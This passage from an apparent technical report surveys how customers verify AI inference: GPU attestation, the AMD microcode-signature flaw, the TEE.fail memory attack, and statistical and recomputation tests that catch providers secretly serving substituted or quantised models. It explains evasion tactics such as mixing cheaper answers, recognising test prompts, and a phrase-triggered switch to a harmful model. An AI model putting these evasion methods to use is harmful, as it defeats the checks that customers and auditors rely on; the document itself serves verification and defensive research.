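In the Gemini pilot, the model processed AVERI's prompts on an NVIDIA H100. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out how an H100 proves that it is genuine and runs the right firmware. They studied NVIDIA's open-source drivers and intercepted the messages between the drivers and the chip.

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip's fuses and issues a certificate for it.
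2. When the graphics processor starts, code in its read-only memory checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware. The chip then combines its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to derive an attestation key, and certifies this key with the fused one.
3. A verifier program in the confidential virtual machine collects five certificates, which lead from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a tampered driver could supply a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA server whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
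4. The verifier requests a report. The chip returns 64 records, each with the digest of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and signs them with the attestation key.
5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference integrity manifests, which are signed lists of the acceptable digests for each version of the driver and firmware, and compares them with the report.
6. If everything matches, the user can allow the graphics processor to start work.

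NVIDIA is the source of nearly all the evidence.

| What the verifier wants to know | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Is the chip genuine? | NVIDIA's certificate for a key that NVIDIA installed |
| Has NVIDIA withdrawn its approval? | NVIDIA's revocation server |
| Which firmware is running? | A report from NVIDIA's hardware and firmware |
| Is this firmware acceptable? | NVIDIA's manifest |
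| What does the firmware do? | NVIDIA's overviews and patents |
| Did all the checks succeed? | The customer's own verifier, or NVIDIA's |

Customers can take over only the last of these tasks from NVIDIA. The company publishes the source code of its verification tools, so customers can run the comparison themselves. Or they can use NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which checks the graphics processor's report together with the CPU's measurements and returns a result.

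Independent verifiers are still incomplete. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a test with an H200, the H100's successor, in which the open-source verifier Trustee did not support all the measurements in the report, so the researchers checked only the ones it recognised.

NVIDIA normally sells its chips for others to operate and has no access to the data. Relying on NVIDIA is therefore less of a concern for most customers than relying on a company that both makes and operates the hardware, as Google does in Private AI Compute.

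### The link to the CPU's report

A graphics processor's report doesn't identify the computer the chip is in, so a remote user has to rely on the software in the confidential virtual machine for that information. NVIDIA's driver in the virtual machine establishes a shared secret with the graphics processor, and both derive keys from it to encrypt the data they exchange. The user can check the CPU's report to see whether the virtual machine contains the right driver and verifier.

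Operators can also combine the two reports. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system in which the virtual machine places the graphics processor's report in a free field of the Intel report, so that Intel's signature covers both. However, the Intel processor signs whatever its guest software puts in that field. If an attacker can forge the Intel signature, the combination proves nothing about the graphics processor.

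A false report can also let someone steal a developer's model. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* recommends that developers send encrypted weights to a customer's data centre and have a separate service release the decryption key once attestation succeeds. Someone who forged the attestation would receive the key.

### What researchers can't determine about the H100

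Gu and colleagues could not establish which part of the H100 produces the attestation report. NVIDIA engineers said in a talk that one internal processor produces it, but in NVIDIA's patents a different one does. Gu and colleagues point out that which processor does it makes no difference to security, because customers must trust both.

The host normally controls a graphics processor through registers, small storage locations that hold its settings and status. In confidential mode, a firewall should hide most of them from the host. The researchers tried to read all 4.2 million possible locations on an H100 and found that 99.78% returned zero, as intended, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA hasn't documented the contents of all these registers, so the researchers could not tell whether any of them reveals something about a customer's work. They asked NVIDIA why the registers need to stay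 visible.

The researchers also found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the graphics processor but leaves some of the accompanying information readable. A malicious host could see when the driver sends commands, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. The researchers found several weaknesses without the firmware's source code, but they could only speculate about the protection for CUDA, the NVIDIA software that AI programs use to run calculations, because the relevant code is closed. They therefore couldn't assess the path that carries model weights and prompts.

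### The defence of closed firmware

Trask and colleagues argue that customers can't avoid relying on the manufacturer for closed chips and firmware, and that the risk is limited. Customers already trust the manufacturer, because every attestation depends on its root key. The chip's signing key depends on the firmware's security version, so a machine can't claim to run a newer version than it does, and customers can reject anything below a minimum version. Every customer also gets the same firmware, so an operator can't alter it to target one of them.

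A dishonest manufacturer wouldn't need to tamper with the firmware. It could generate a key on an ordinary computer, certify that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and sign any measurement it liked. Publishing the firmware wouldn't prevent this. But even an honest manufacturer that guards its root key perfectly can write firmware with a serious bug, and anyone who finds the bug can exploit it.

Binding the version to the key is useful once somebody has reported a flaw. WhatsApp's app now uses AMD's certificates to detect outdated firmware that misreports its version. But a minimum version can't protect anyone from an unknown flaw. A version number also doesn't identify the exact firmware, because a manufacturer could sign two different programs with the same number. NVIDIA's report is better in this respect because it contains digests. Outsiders could compare digests from many machines and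 notice if one differed, even without knowing what the firmware does.

The claim that everyone gets the same firmware is fair if the concern is tampering by the operator. A cloud host doesn't have the manufacturer's signing key, so it can only choose among the manufacturer's releases. But the manufacturer could still sign a special version for one customer, perhaps because a government ordered it to, and the checks that Gu and colleagues describe don't include a public log that would expose this. The claim also assumes that the chip reliably rejects firmware the manufacturer hasn't signed, which five generations of AMD's server processors didn't do.

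### The AMD microcode flaw

Five Google security researchers reported to AMD on 25 September 2024 that its processors could accept microcode from someone other than AMD (The Hacker News, 2025). AMD confirmed that an attacker with administrator rights on the host could load malicious microcode and break the protection of confidential virtual machines. Because of this flaw, users had to trust the cloud host's administrators, whom the TEE is supposed to keep out.

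The mistake was in the signature check. A processor should hash a microcode update and compare the result with the value that the manufacturer signed. AMD used a function called CMAC instead of a hash function, according to a post quoted in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) from Openwall, which hosts a mailing list on software security. CMAC is designed for two parties who share a secret key, and it doesn't necessarily protect against someone who knows the key. AMD's key wasn't secret. According to Google's researchers, whom Openwall also quotes, AMD had taken it from an example in a document by NIST, the US standards agency. AMD used the same key from its first generation of Zen processors to at least the fourth.

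| | |
|---|---|
| Server processors affected | EPYC 7001, 7002, 7003, 9004 and 9005 series |
| AMD's severity rating | High (7.2 out of 10) |
| First fixes sent to computer makers | 13 December 2024 |
| Public announcement | 3 February 2025 |
| 9005 series added to the list | 7 April 2025 |

AMD treated the flaw as its own responsibility and fixed it with new microcode. On some processors it also updated the security firmware so that customers could confirm the fix through attestation. On the 7003 series, for example, a customer can reject reports with a firmware level below 24. This is what Trask and colleagues mean when they call the manufacturer's power constrained. But customers had no safe version to demand until AMD wrote one, eleven weeks after Google's report. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) points out that a complete fix also requires a new BIOS, the software that starts the machine,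 so operators then depended on their computer makers as well.

Published source code would probably have exposed this flaw sooner. A cryptographer reading the code would have had good reason to question the use of CMAC, and could have found the key with a web search. One participant in the Openwall discussion thought AMD hadn't realised that the key's secrecy would matter. A second reader often catches that sort of misunderstanding. Google's researchers found the flaw without AMD's help, but only after AMD had sold several generations of affected processors.

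A confidential review by a good cryptographer might have worked just as well as publishing the code. Either would ideally happen before manufacture, because the faulty check was in the processor's read-only memory, which can't be changed afterward, and attackers can read published code too.

### TEE.fail

Source code would not have helped against TEE.fail, the physical attack that Imamura cited. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) credits the attack to researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, who connected a device to a server's memory and observed the encrypted traffic. The attack needs less than $1,000 of equipment and works on Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and on Xeon 6.

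On Intel machines, the researchers extracted the attestation key itself. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum developer forum, says they signed a TDX report that contained nonsensical measurements but passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

On AMD machines, the researchers stole the signing keys of a program running inside a confidential virtual machine. The Hacker News reports that they succeeded even with ciphertext hiding enabled, an AMD feature that stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory.

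The attack also undermined NVIDIA's attestation, although it didn't break the graphics processor. NVIDIA's system uses the confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor, the researchers told SecurityWeek. Once they could fake the virtual machine, they could present a report from a genuine graphics processor in another computer as if it came from their own.

TEE.fail shows that a cloud provider could recover data from an enclave on current server processors by physically inspecting the memory. Trask and colleagues write that this isn't possible. The finding matters for their own pilot because Google owned the TDX machine that processed AVERI's prompts. There is no sign that Google attempted such an attack, and The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone using it outside research.

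Intel and AMD both responded that their products' protection does not cover physical attacks of this type, and AMD said it had no plans for mitigations. Customers may be surprised, because Gu and colleagues describe a usual threat model in which attackers may have physical access to the host and may read its memory. That model excludes only sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's packaging. An inexpensive device on the memory connection falls somewhere between the attacks the model includes and those it excludes.

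New firmware can't remove the weakness. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that current processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Changing this requires a new encryption engine in the chip. An older version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with each write and resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. The weakness therefore comes from a known design choice rather than a mistake that someone reading the source code might have caught.

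### Proving who has the machine

Because the attack requires physical access, the simplest defence is to use machines that belong to a neutral party such as a large cloud provider, as Imamura recommends for audits. But an ordinary attestation report doesn't show where the chip is. An attacker can buy a processor, extract its key at home and claim that the resulting reports come from a well-guarded data centre.

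Several schemes address this by recording which chips belong to which organisation. In Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, for example, each processor has a unique identification number, which appears in its attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificate. The organisation that owns the machine signs and publishes a certificate containing this number. A customer verifies the attestation as usual, then checks that the number matches one of the organisation's certificates. A thief who has extracted a key from another chip fails the check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the stolen key to that chip's number. In Sakurai's tests, the additional check took about five milliseconds.

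According to Flashbots, a company that develops attested services for the Ethereum blockchain, Google already runs a public registry where anyone can check whether a TDX processor belongs to its cloud. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding evidence from a second security chip, the TPM, which the cloud provider certifies. The table combines these with the other schemes Sakurai compares.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
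|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK keys | AMD and the cloud provider | Work only with SEV-SNP, and AMD intends them for cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner | Work only with SGX and TDX |
| Google's host registry | Google | Covers only Google's machines |
| Data Center Execution Assurance (*Proof of Cloud*) | The cloud provider, through a TPM | The TPM takes 300 to 550 milliseconds and may have flaws of its own |
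| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Members must witness the machine in person or carry out other costly checks |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Customers rely on that organisation's physical security |

All of these protect customers from outsiders who pose as a trusted host, but not from the host itself. If AVERI had looked up the machine in Google's registry, it would have learned that the machine belonged to Google, the company it wanted to hide its prompts from. An evaluator in that position would do better to rent the machine from a competing cloud provider. Apple's two-vendor rule also offers partial protection.

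When strangers supply the computers, there may be no trustworthy host. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* describes such a network, in which each virtual machine must keep the same internet address. This makes it harder to copy a virtual machine to another computer, but it doesn't stop a computer's owner from attaching a device to the memory.

Revocation works much better for the AMD flaw than for TEE.fail. After AMD released its fix, customers could reject the old versions and use the new one. TEE.fail has no fix, and rejecting every affected processor would shut down most services that use TDX. A manufacturer can revoke individual chips, but only if it learns that someone has extracted their keys, and it may never find out. Sakurai adds that the manufacturer may take time to act, so TEE Anchor lets the owner withdraw its own certificate at once.

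### Open roots of trust

Engineers have also developed open-source designs for the part of the chip that attestation depends on. OpenTitan, which Google and the British non-profit lowRISC launched in 2019, publishes the digital circuit design and firmware of a complete security chip. Caliptra, announced in 2022 by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is a smaller open-source block that manufacturers can build into their own processors. It holds the keys that identify the chip and measures the firmware as the processor starts.

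Outsiders can examine how an open root of trust checks signatures, so a mistake like AMD's would be easier to find there. The rest of the processor can stay closed, however. An open root of trust can report the digest of NVIDIA's firmware without revealing what that firmware does. It also doesn't change how the processor encrypts its memory, so a server with a perfect open root of trust could still be vulnerable to TEE.fail if an attacker can read other secrets from memory.

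It is also hard to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. Nobody can rebuild a chip from its source as they can a program, and a digest reported by the chip does not prove a match, because an altered chip could report the expected value. A laboratory can remove the chip's layers one by one and compare pictures of the circuits with the design, but this is expensive and destroys the chip, so the one running in the server has not itself been checked.

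Parts of the design may also be unavailable, because a chip factory usually supplies its own memory blocks and the basic cells that make up the circuits, and treats these as trade secrets. Most customers can accept this because they have no reason to suspect that a manufacturer sabotages its own products. For them, an open design mainly protects against the manufacturer's mistakes.

### Verifiers who distrust the manufacturer

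Two rival states that wanted to limit the development of AI could not rely on the manufacturer's signature. Suppose they agree that neither will train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. If one state's data centres use chips from its own companies, the other has to assume that the government could order those companies to sign false reports. If the chips come from the rival's companies, the state that operates them may fear that they contain a backdoor, which the signature can't rule out.

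James Petrie, Onni Aarne and their co-authors proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees for such situations in a series of reports in 2025. The two main parts of their system are a guarantee processor, which monitors how an AI chip is used and checks whether that use complies with agreed rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the processor and the chip from physical tampering. In the design they examine most closely, the guarantee processor has direct access to the data entering and leaving the AI chip, so it doesn't have to rely on the chip to report its own activity.

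Petrie and his co-authors want the system to be fully open source so that every party can audit it. In practice, each state would need the guarantee processor's circuit design, its firmware with a reproducible build, and the rules it enforces. Each would also need a say in updates, because a party that can sign new firmware on its own can change the rules. The models, training data and training code could remain secret, since the guarantee processor would report only whether their owner had kept to the agreement. The AI chip's design could perhaps remain closed as well, if the guarantee processor can observe everything it needs to from outside the chip.

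The enclosure has to withstand attacks much stronger than TEE.fail, because the machine's owner is a state with its own laboratories and as much time as it wants. State ownership also rules out neutral hosting unless the states agree to put the machines in a third country.

Inspectors would still have to check that the finished guarantee processors match the published design. They could choose some at random and take them apart. If a share *f* of a large batch has been altered and the inspectors examine *n* chips, their chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, assuming they recognise any alteration in the chips they examine. If 5% of the chips are altered, examining 60 gives a 95% chance. If only one chip in a thousand is altered, examining 60 gives a chance of about 6%.

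This is more encouraging for checking a limit on training than for protecting secrets. A state hiding a large training run needs many machines that report falsely, so sampling is more likely to detect the fraud. A spy may need only one altered chip in the right data centre, and the guarantee processor would be an ideal place to hide a backdoor because it has access to all the data. States may therefore insist on making the guarantee processors for their own data centres, and the other side's inspectors would then have to decide whether sampling gives them enough confidence in the result.

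## Detecting a substituted or altered model from its outputs

Most companies that sell access to language models publish no server code and offer no attestation. Their customers receive answers through an API and must trust the company's claim about which model produced them. If the company secretly serves a smaller or quantised model to save money, customers can look for signs of this in the answers.

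An outsider can send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the answers statistically. A verifier who has the model's weights can also recompute some of the answers and check that the results agree.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model normally picks each token at random from several likely ones, so its answers to the same prompt vary and comparing single answers doesn't work. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares many answers from the service with many from the trusted copy. It uses a two-sample test, which checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

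Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

Here *y* and *y*′ are two answers to the same prompt from the trusted copy, *z* and *z*′ are two answers from the service, and E is the average over such pairs. The function *k* counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets match at about as many positions, on average, as answers from the same set, and the MMD is close to zero.

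Suppose the prompt asks for a colour. The trusted copy outputs "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, while the service outputs "red" 60% of the time and "blue" 40%. Two answers from the trusted copy agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two from the service agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. One answer from each agrees with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

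With a limited number of answers, the MMD can be above zero by chance alone. The tester therefore calculates it for many pairs of answer sets from the trusted copy, and reports a mismatch only if the service's MMD is higher than 95% of these values. This sets the false-alarm rate at 5%. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with an average of 10 answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer. Against quantised and watermarked versions of five Llama and Mistral models, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from the 32-bit originals. It had more than a 50% chance of detecting a model fine-tuned (trained further) on just 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It nearly always detected a completely different model, though its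 power fell to about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family.

In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released. No test cost more than a dollar. The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test. The researchers disclosed this connection and told none of the companies about the work before publication. Providers change their software often, so the results describe the services only as they were when tested.

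### How a provider can hide a substitution

Cai, Shi and colleagues (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025) tried to defeat this test by mixing answers from a full Llama model with answers from an 8-bit version, as a provider might by sending only some requests to the cheaper copy. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it flags an honest provider. With a smaller model, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the 8-bit version.

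The finding for the smaller model conflicts with the 2024 results, in which the test was good at detecting 8-bit weights. Cai and colleagues calculated their false-alarm threshold by shuffling answers between the two sets, which can reduce the test's power. But Gao and colleagues saw the same trends with both procedures, so the shuffling probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Simpler methods did no better.

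- Text classifiers can tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but they were right only about 50% of the time when they had to separate a model from its quantised version.
- Asking a model for its name reveals nothing about quantisation, and a hidden system prompt can make another company's model claim to be Llama.
- Benchmark scores barely change. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

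A provider can also recognise known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Taking more samples doesn't expose the substitution, because every answer the tester sees comes from the genuine model.

### Newer tests of 2026

Tests published in 2026 need fewer resources to make the comparison. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. The test consists of repeated requests to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Language models are poor at choosing at random, and each favours different options. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the same bias to identify models from single-token answers.

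Miao and colleagues calculate a *p*-value for each question, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were the same. They combine the *p*-values with the Cauchy combination test. In its equally weighted form, for *J* questions:

*T* = (1/*J*) Σ tan((½ − *p*<sub>*j*</sub>)π), combined *p* ≈ ½ − arctan(*T*)/π

Suppose four of five questions provide no evidence of a difference, with *p* = 0.5, and the fifth gives *p* = 0.001. The four contribute zero and the fifth contributes about 318, so *T* is about 64 and the combined *p*-value is 0.005. An ordinary average of the five *p*-values would be 0.4, obscuring the one question that distinguishes the models.

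The researchers tested all 240 combinations in which one of 16 models secretly replaces another. They report high detection rates with five questions and 250 requests at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. For the four models whose costs they estimated, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 when the trusted model's answers were stored for reuse.

The test's main weakness is that it may also flag a relay that serves the right model with a different system prompt or settings. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that it can't tell such a change from a substitution. A relay could also learn to recognise requests to pick a random colour.

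Mixing is still a problem, but newer tests handle it better. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that measures how unlikely the answers would be if the claimed model had written them. With 400 requests, of which 10% went to a substitute, the test had a power of at least 70% in 14 of 16 settings and at least 96% in 12. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. With 200 requests, the test's power against it was between 33% and 69% in three of the settings, and never exceeded 7% on long answers from the developer's own platform. These substitutes were other models or releases, which are generally easier to detect than the 8-bit copy that Cai and colleagues used.

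Quantisation remains harder to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) detected a 4-bit version of a 4-billion-parameter model with every test question, but detecting 4-bit versions of smaller models depended on the question.

When the weights are secret, the developer's own API can serve as the trusted copy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the MMD test to three unofficial resellers of commercial models. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" answered mathematics and science questions differently from the official versions. The paper also warns that passing the test does not certify a provider, because the test covers only the prompts the tester tried.

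### Why exact recomputation fails

A verifier with the weights can rerun a prompt and compare the answers, but a difference does not by itself show tampering, even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token instead of choosing at random. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services at this setting, no output exactly matched what the same models produced on the researchers' own machines.

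The main reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In bf16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which the computer rounds back to 256, and adding a second 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two ones first and then adding their sum to 256 gives 258. A graphics processor splits long sums into parts, and the split depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling.

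These differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first, and every later token depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which running the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on the same software produced 80 different answers. Software that fixes the order of the additions can prevent this, but only if the provider and verifier use the same software and type of chip.

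The verifier therefore has to decide how much disagreement is normal. It feeds the prompt and the provider's answer into its own copy of the model instead of generating a new answer. This gives the model's internal values and token predictions at every position, based on the same preceding text. It is also faster than generating an answer, because the model can process a finished text in one pass but has to write a new one token by token. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a model trained with the help of strangers' computers, says its verifier was up to 100 times as fast as generation.

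Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need to tolerate noise, but they are far too slow. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimates that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days.

### Comparing internal values

Ong and colleagues developed TOPLOC, a method in which the provider sends evidence along with its answer. This evidence comes from the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next.

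1. For every 32 tokens, the provider takes the activations of the last layer and selects the 128 largest.
2. It encodes their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes up 258 bytes.
3. The verifier runs the same text through its own copy of the model and finds its own 128 largest activations.
4. It compares the two sets and rejects the answer if they differ too much.

Ong and colleagues use the largest activations because rounding affects them least. A computer stores each number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. For the bf16 format, the verifier rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also rejects the answer if, among the numbers whose exponents match, the mantissas differ by a mean of more than 10 or a median of more than 8.

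In the experiments, at most 28 exponents differed when the researchers changed only the type of graphics processor, the number of processors or the software for one step of the calculation. At least 125 differed when they used a different model, and even a short hidden instruction to praise tacos in every answer changed at least 67. They report no false alarms and no missed alterations, but they chose the thresholds after examining the errors in these experiments, so error rates could be higher elsewhere.

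The gap was much narrower for 8-bit weights, and Ong and colleagues think their method may recognise these only if the provider and verifier use the same hardware and software. They also expect it to have difficulty detecting small prompt changes and light fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds fail to detect minor changes such as quantisation.

Their own method, Activation-DiFR, is more sensitive. The provider multiplies its activations *a* by a random matrix *P* that both sides know and sends the much shorter result *f* = *Pa*. The verifier does the same with its own activations *â*, then calculates the distance ‖*Pa* − *Pâ*‖. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so a large distance means the original activations also differed. To learn what distance is normal, the verifier first measures distances between honest runs.

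Matching activations prove that somebody ran the text through the right model, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could write the answer with a small model and then run it through the large one to produce matching activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the provider would then have to do the computation it wanted to avoid, but they also estimate that processing a finished text is three to five times as fast as writing it, so the provider could still save money.

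### Comparing tokens

To close this gap, the verifier has to check how the provider chose each token. Token-DiFR, the other method in the same paper, makes the random choice repeatable. The model calculates a score ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> for each possible token *i*. The server adds a random number *g*<sub>*i*</sub>, multiplied by the temperature *T*, to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can predict the choice.

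If the verifier expects token *v* and the provider returned token *c*, the score for that position is:

δ = (ℓ<sub>*v*</sub> + *Tg*<sub>*v*</sub>) − (ℓ<sub>*c*</sub> + *Tg*<sub>*c*</sub>)

Suppose the verifier calculates a total of 7.31 for "warm", 7.29 for "mild" and 3.30 for "purple". If the provider returned "warm", δ is zero. If it returned "mild", δ is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If it returned "purple", δ is 4.01, which is much more suspicious. The verifier limits the effect of extreme values and averages δ over many tokens.

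The researchers tested both methods on three open models. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. A value of 1 means the scores perfectly separate altered batches of tokens from honest ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The values cover only thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest batches.

| Alteration | Token-DiFR, 300 tokens | Token-DiFR, 1,000 tokens | Token-DiFR, 10,000 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 16 tokens |
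|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit KV cache (stored results that the model reuses for later tokens) | 0.587 | 0.718 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.506 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.507 |

Karvonen and colleagues report in their abstract that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999. That figure includes thresholds with false-alarm rates above 1%. Keeping the rate below 1% requires closer to 1,000 tokens, which is still only a few pages of text.

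Token-DiFR missed the temperature change because the honest runs came from different types of hardware, which made the normal range wider. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. Activation-DiFR can't reliably detect a wrong seed or temperature because these affect only the choice of tokens, not the calculation before it.

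Token-DiFR is harder for a provider to evade than a statistical comparison. The researchers adjusted the temperature of a quantised model until its answers were, on average, as likely as those of the original. A test based on that average then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the change. However, Token-DiFR requires the provider to accept a seed from the customer and reveal how it picks tokens. The researchers haven't tested it with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them.

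No seed is needed at temperature zero, so anyone with the weights can already test a provider this way. In November 2025 the researchers sent 2,000 prompts to five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of the original 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, though Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of their difference. As with the statistical tests, a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone cheated. A dishonest provider could also pass this test by running the proper model only for requests at temperature zero.

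*FlashProve-Next* (2026) compares checks on the values passed between layers with checks on each matrix multiplication inside a layer. When a provider rounded the weights to 8 bits, the checks between layers found errors in only 3.3% of the computation (weighted by compute), while the checks on individual multiplications found them in 68.1%. A provider that made the model ignore all but the last 16 tokens escaped the checks between layers entirely. The experiment used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and simulated the 8-bit arithmetic, so the percentages may differ for commercial models.

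### How many answers to check

Recomputing every answer would take a lot of computation, so verifiers check a random sample. As with sampling chips, the chance of catching at least one altered answer is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the fraction altered and *n* is the number checked. This assumes the test always detects a change. If a provider sends 2% of requests to a cheaper model and the verifier checks 150 answers, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.98<sup>150</sup>, or about 95%.

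Real tests sometimes miss an altered answer. If a check detects one with probability *d*, the chance of at least one detection in *n* checks becomes 1 − (1 − *pd*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table shows the effect when *p* is 2%.

| Chance of detecting an altered answer (*d*) | Chance of catching at least one in 150 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 149 |
| 50% | 78% | 299 |
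| 10% | 26% | 1,497 |

Halving *d* roughly doubles the number of checks needed. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* gives the approximation *n* ≈ ln(1/δ)/(*pd*), in the notation used here, where δ is the acceptable chance of missing the fraud. For δ = 5%, *p* = 2% and *d* = 50%, this gives about 300 checks.

By the same calculation, the number of checks a verifier needs depends on where it checks. If it picks pieces of the computation at random in proportion to the compute they use, the percentages from *FlashProve-Next* imply that it needs 90 checks at layer boundaries for a 95% chance of finding the 8-bit rounding, but only three checks of individual multiplications.

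If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, a verifier who checks 150 answers from an honest provider has a 78% chance of flagging at least one. A single flag proves little, so the verifier has to count flags. Suppose the check also detects half of all altered answers. In 5,000 answers, an honest provider would get about 50 flags and a provider that alters 2% of its answers would get about 99, which is a clear difference. With 150 answers, the expected numbers are about 1.5 and 3, so an honest provider could easily get more flags than one that alters answers.

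All these figures assume that the provider doesn't know which answers the verifier will check. If the provider can recognise the test prompts, *p* may be 2% for ordinary customers and zero for the verifier. Recomputation has an advantage here because the verifier can choose from real requests after the provider has answered them. In *INTELLECT-2*, the people who supplied computers were paid for valid work and penalised for invalid work. They didn't know which answers the project would check, so they had a reason to be honest every time.

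### What output tests miss

Every test described here needs a trusted reference to compare outputs with. For an open model, anyone can download the weights and generate one. For a closed model, outsiders have only the developer's API, which helps them check a reseller but not the developer. They can save old answers and test whether the service has changed, as Gao and colleagues suggest, but they can't tell whether the original service ran the model that the developer described. The developer could let an auditor recompute answers with the secret weights, but customers would then have to trust the auditor.

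Behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances is hard to find by sampling. Suppose a provider's software switches to a harmful model whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, and one request in a million contains it. A verifier who checks 10,000 random requests has only a 1% chance of checking one with the phrase. If the provider had instead trained the harmful behaviour into the weights, other answers might change slightly too. Gao and colleagues could detect fine-tuning from answers on unrelated subjects, but they didn't test against someone trying to keep those answers the same.

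Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that a TEE offers the strongest protection against a provider who tries to evade tests. When they ran Llama-3 8B on one H100, the TEE reduced the number of tokens per second by 15% with a single request and by 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. Recomputation has since become a good alternative for open models if the provider cooperates. It doesn't depend on the chip manufacturer, and a stolen attestation key wouldn't help a provider get the right tokens from a cheaper model.

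Testing a service's answers can't show whether it protects its users' privacy, because the provider can store every conversation without changing the answers. Recomputation may create a new privacy risk, because whoever checks an answer has to see the user's prompt. Customers can avoid this risk by checking their own conversations, but they need a computer that can run the model, and many use an API because they don't have one.
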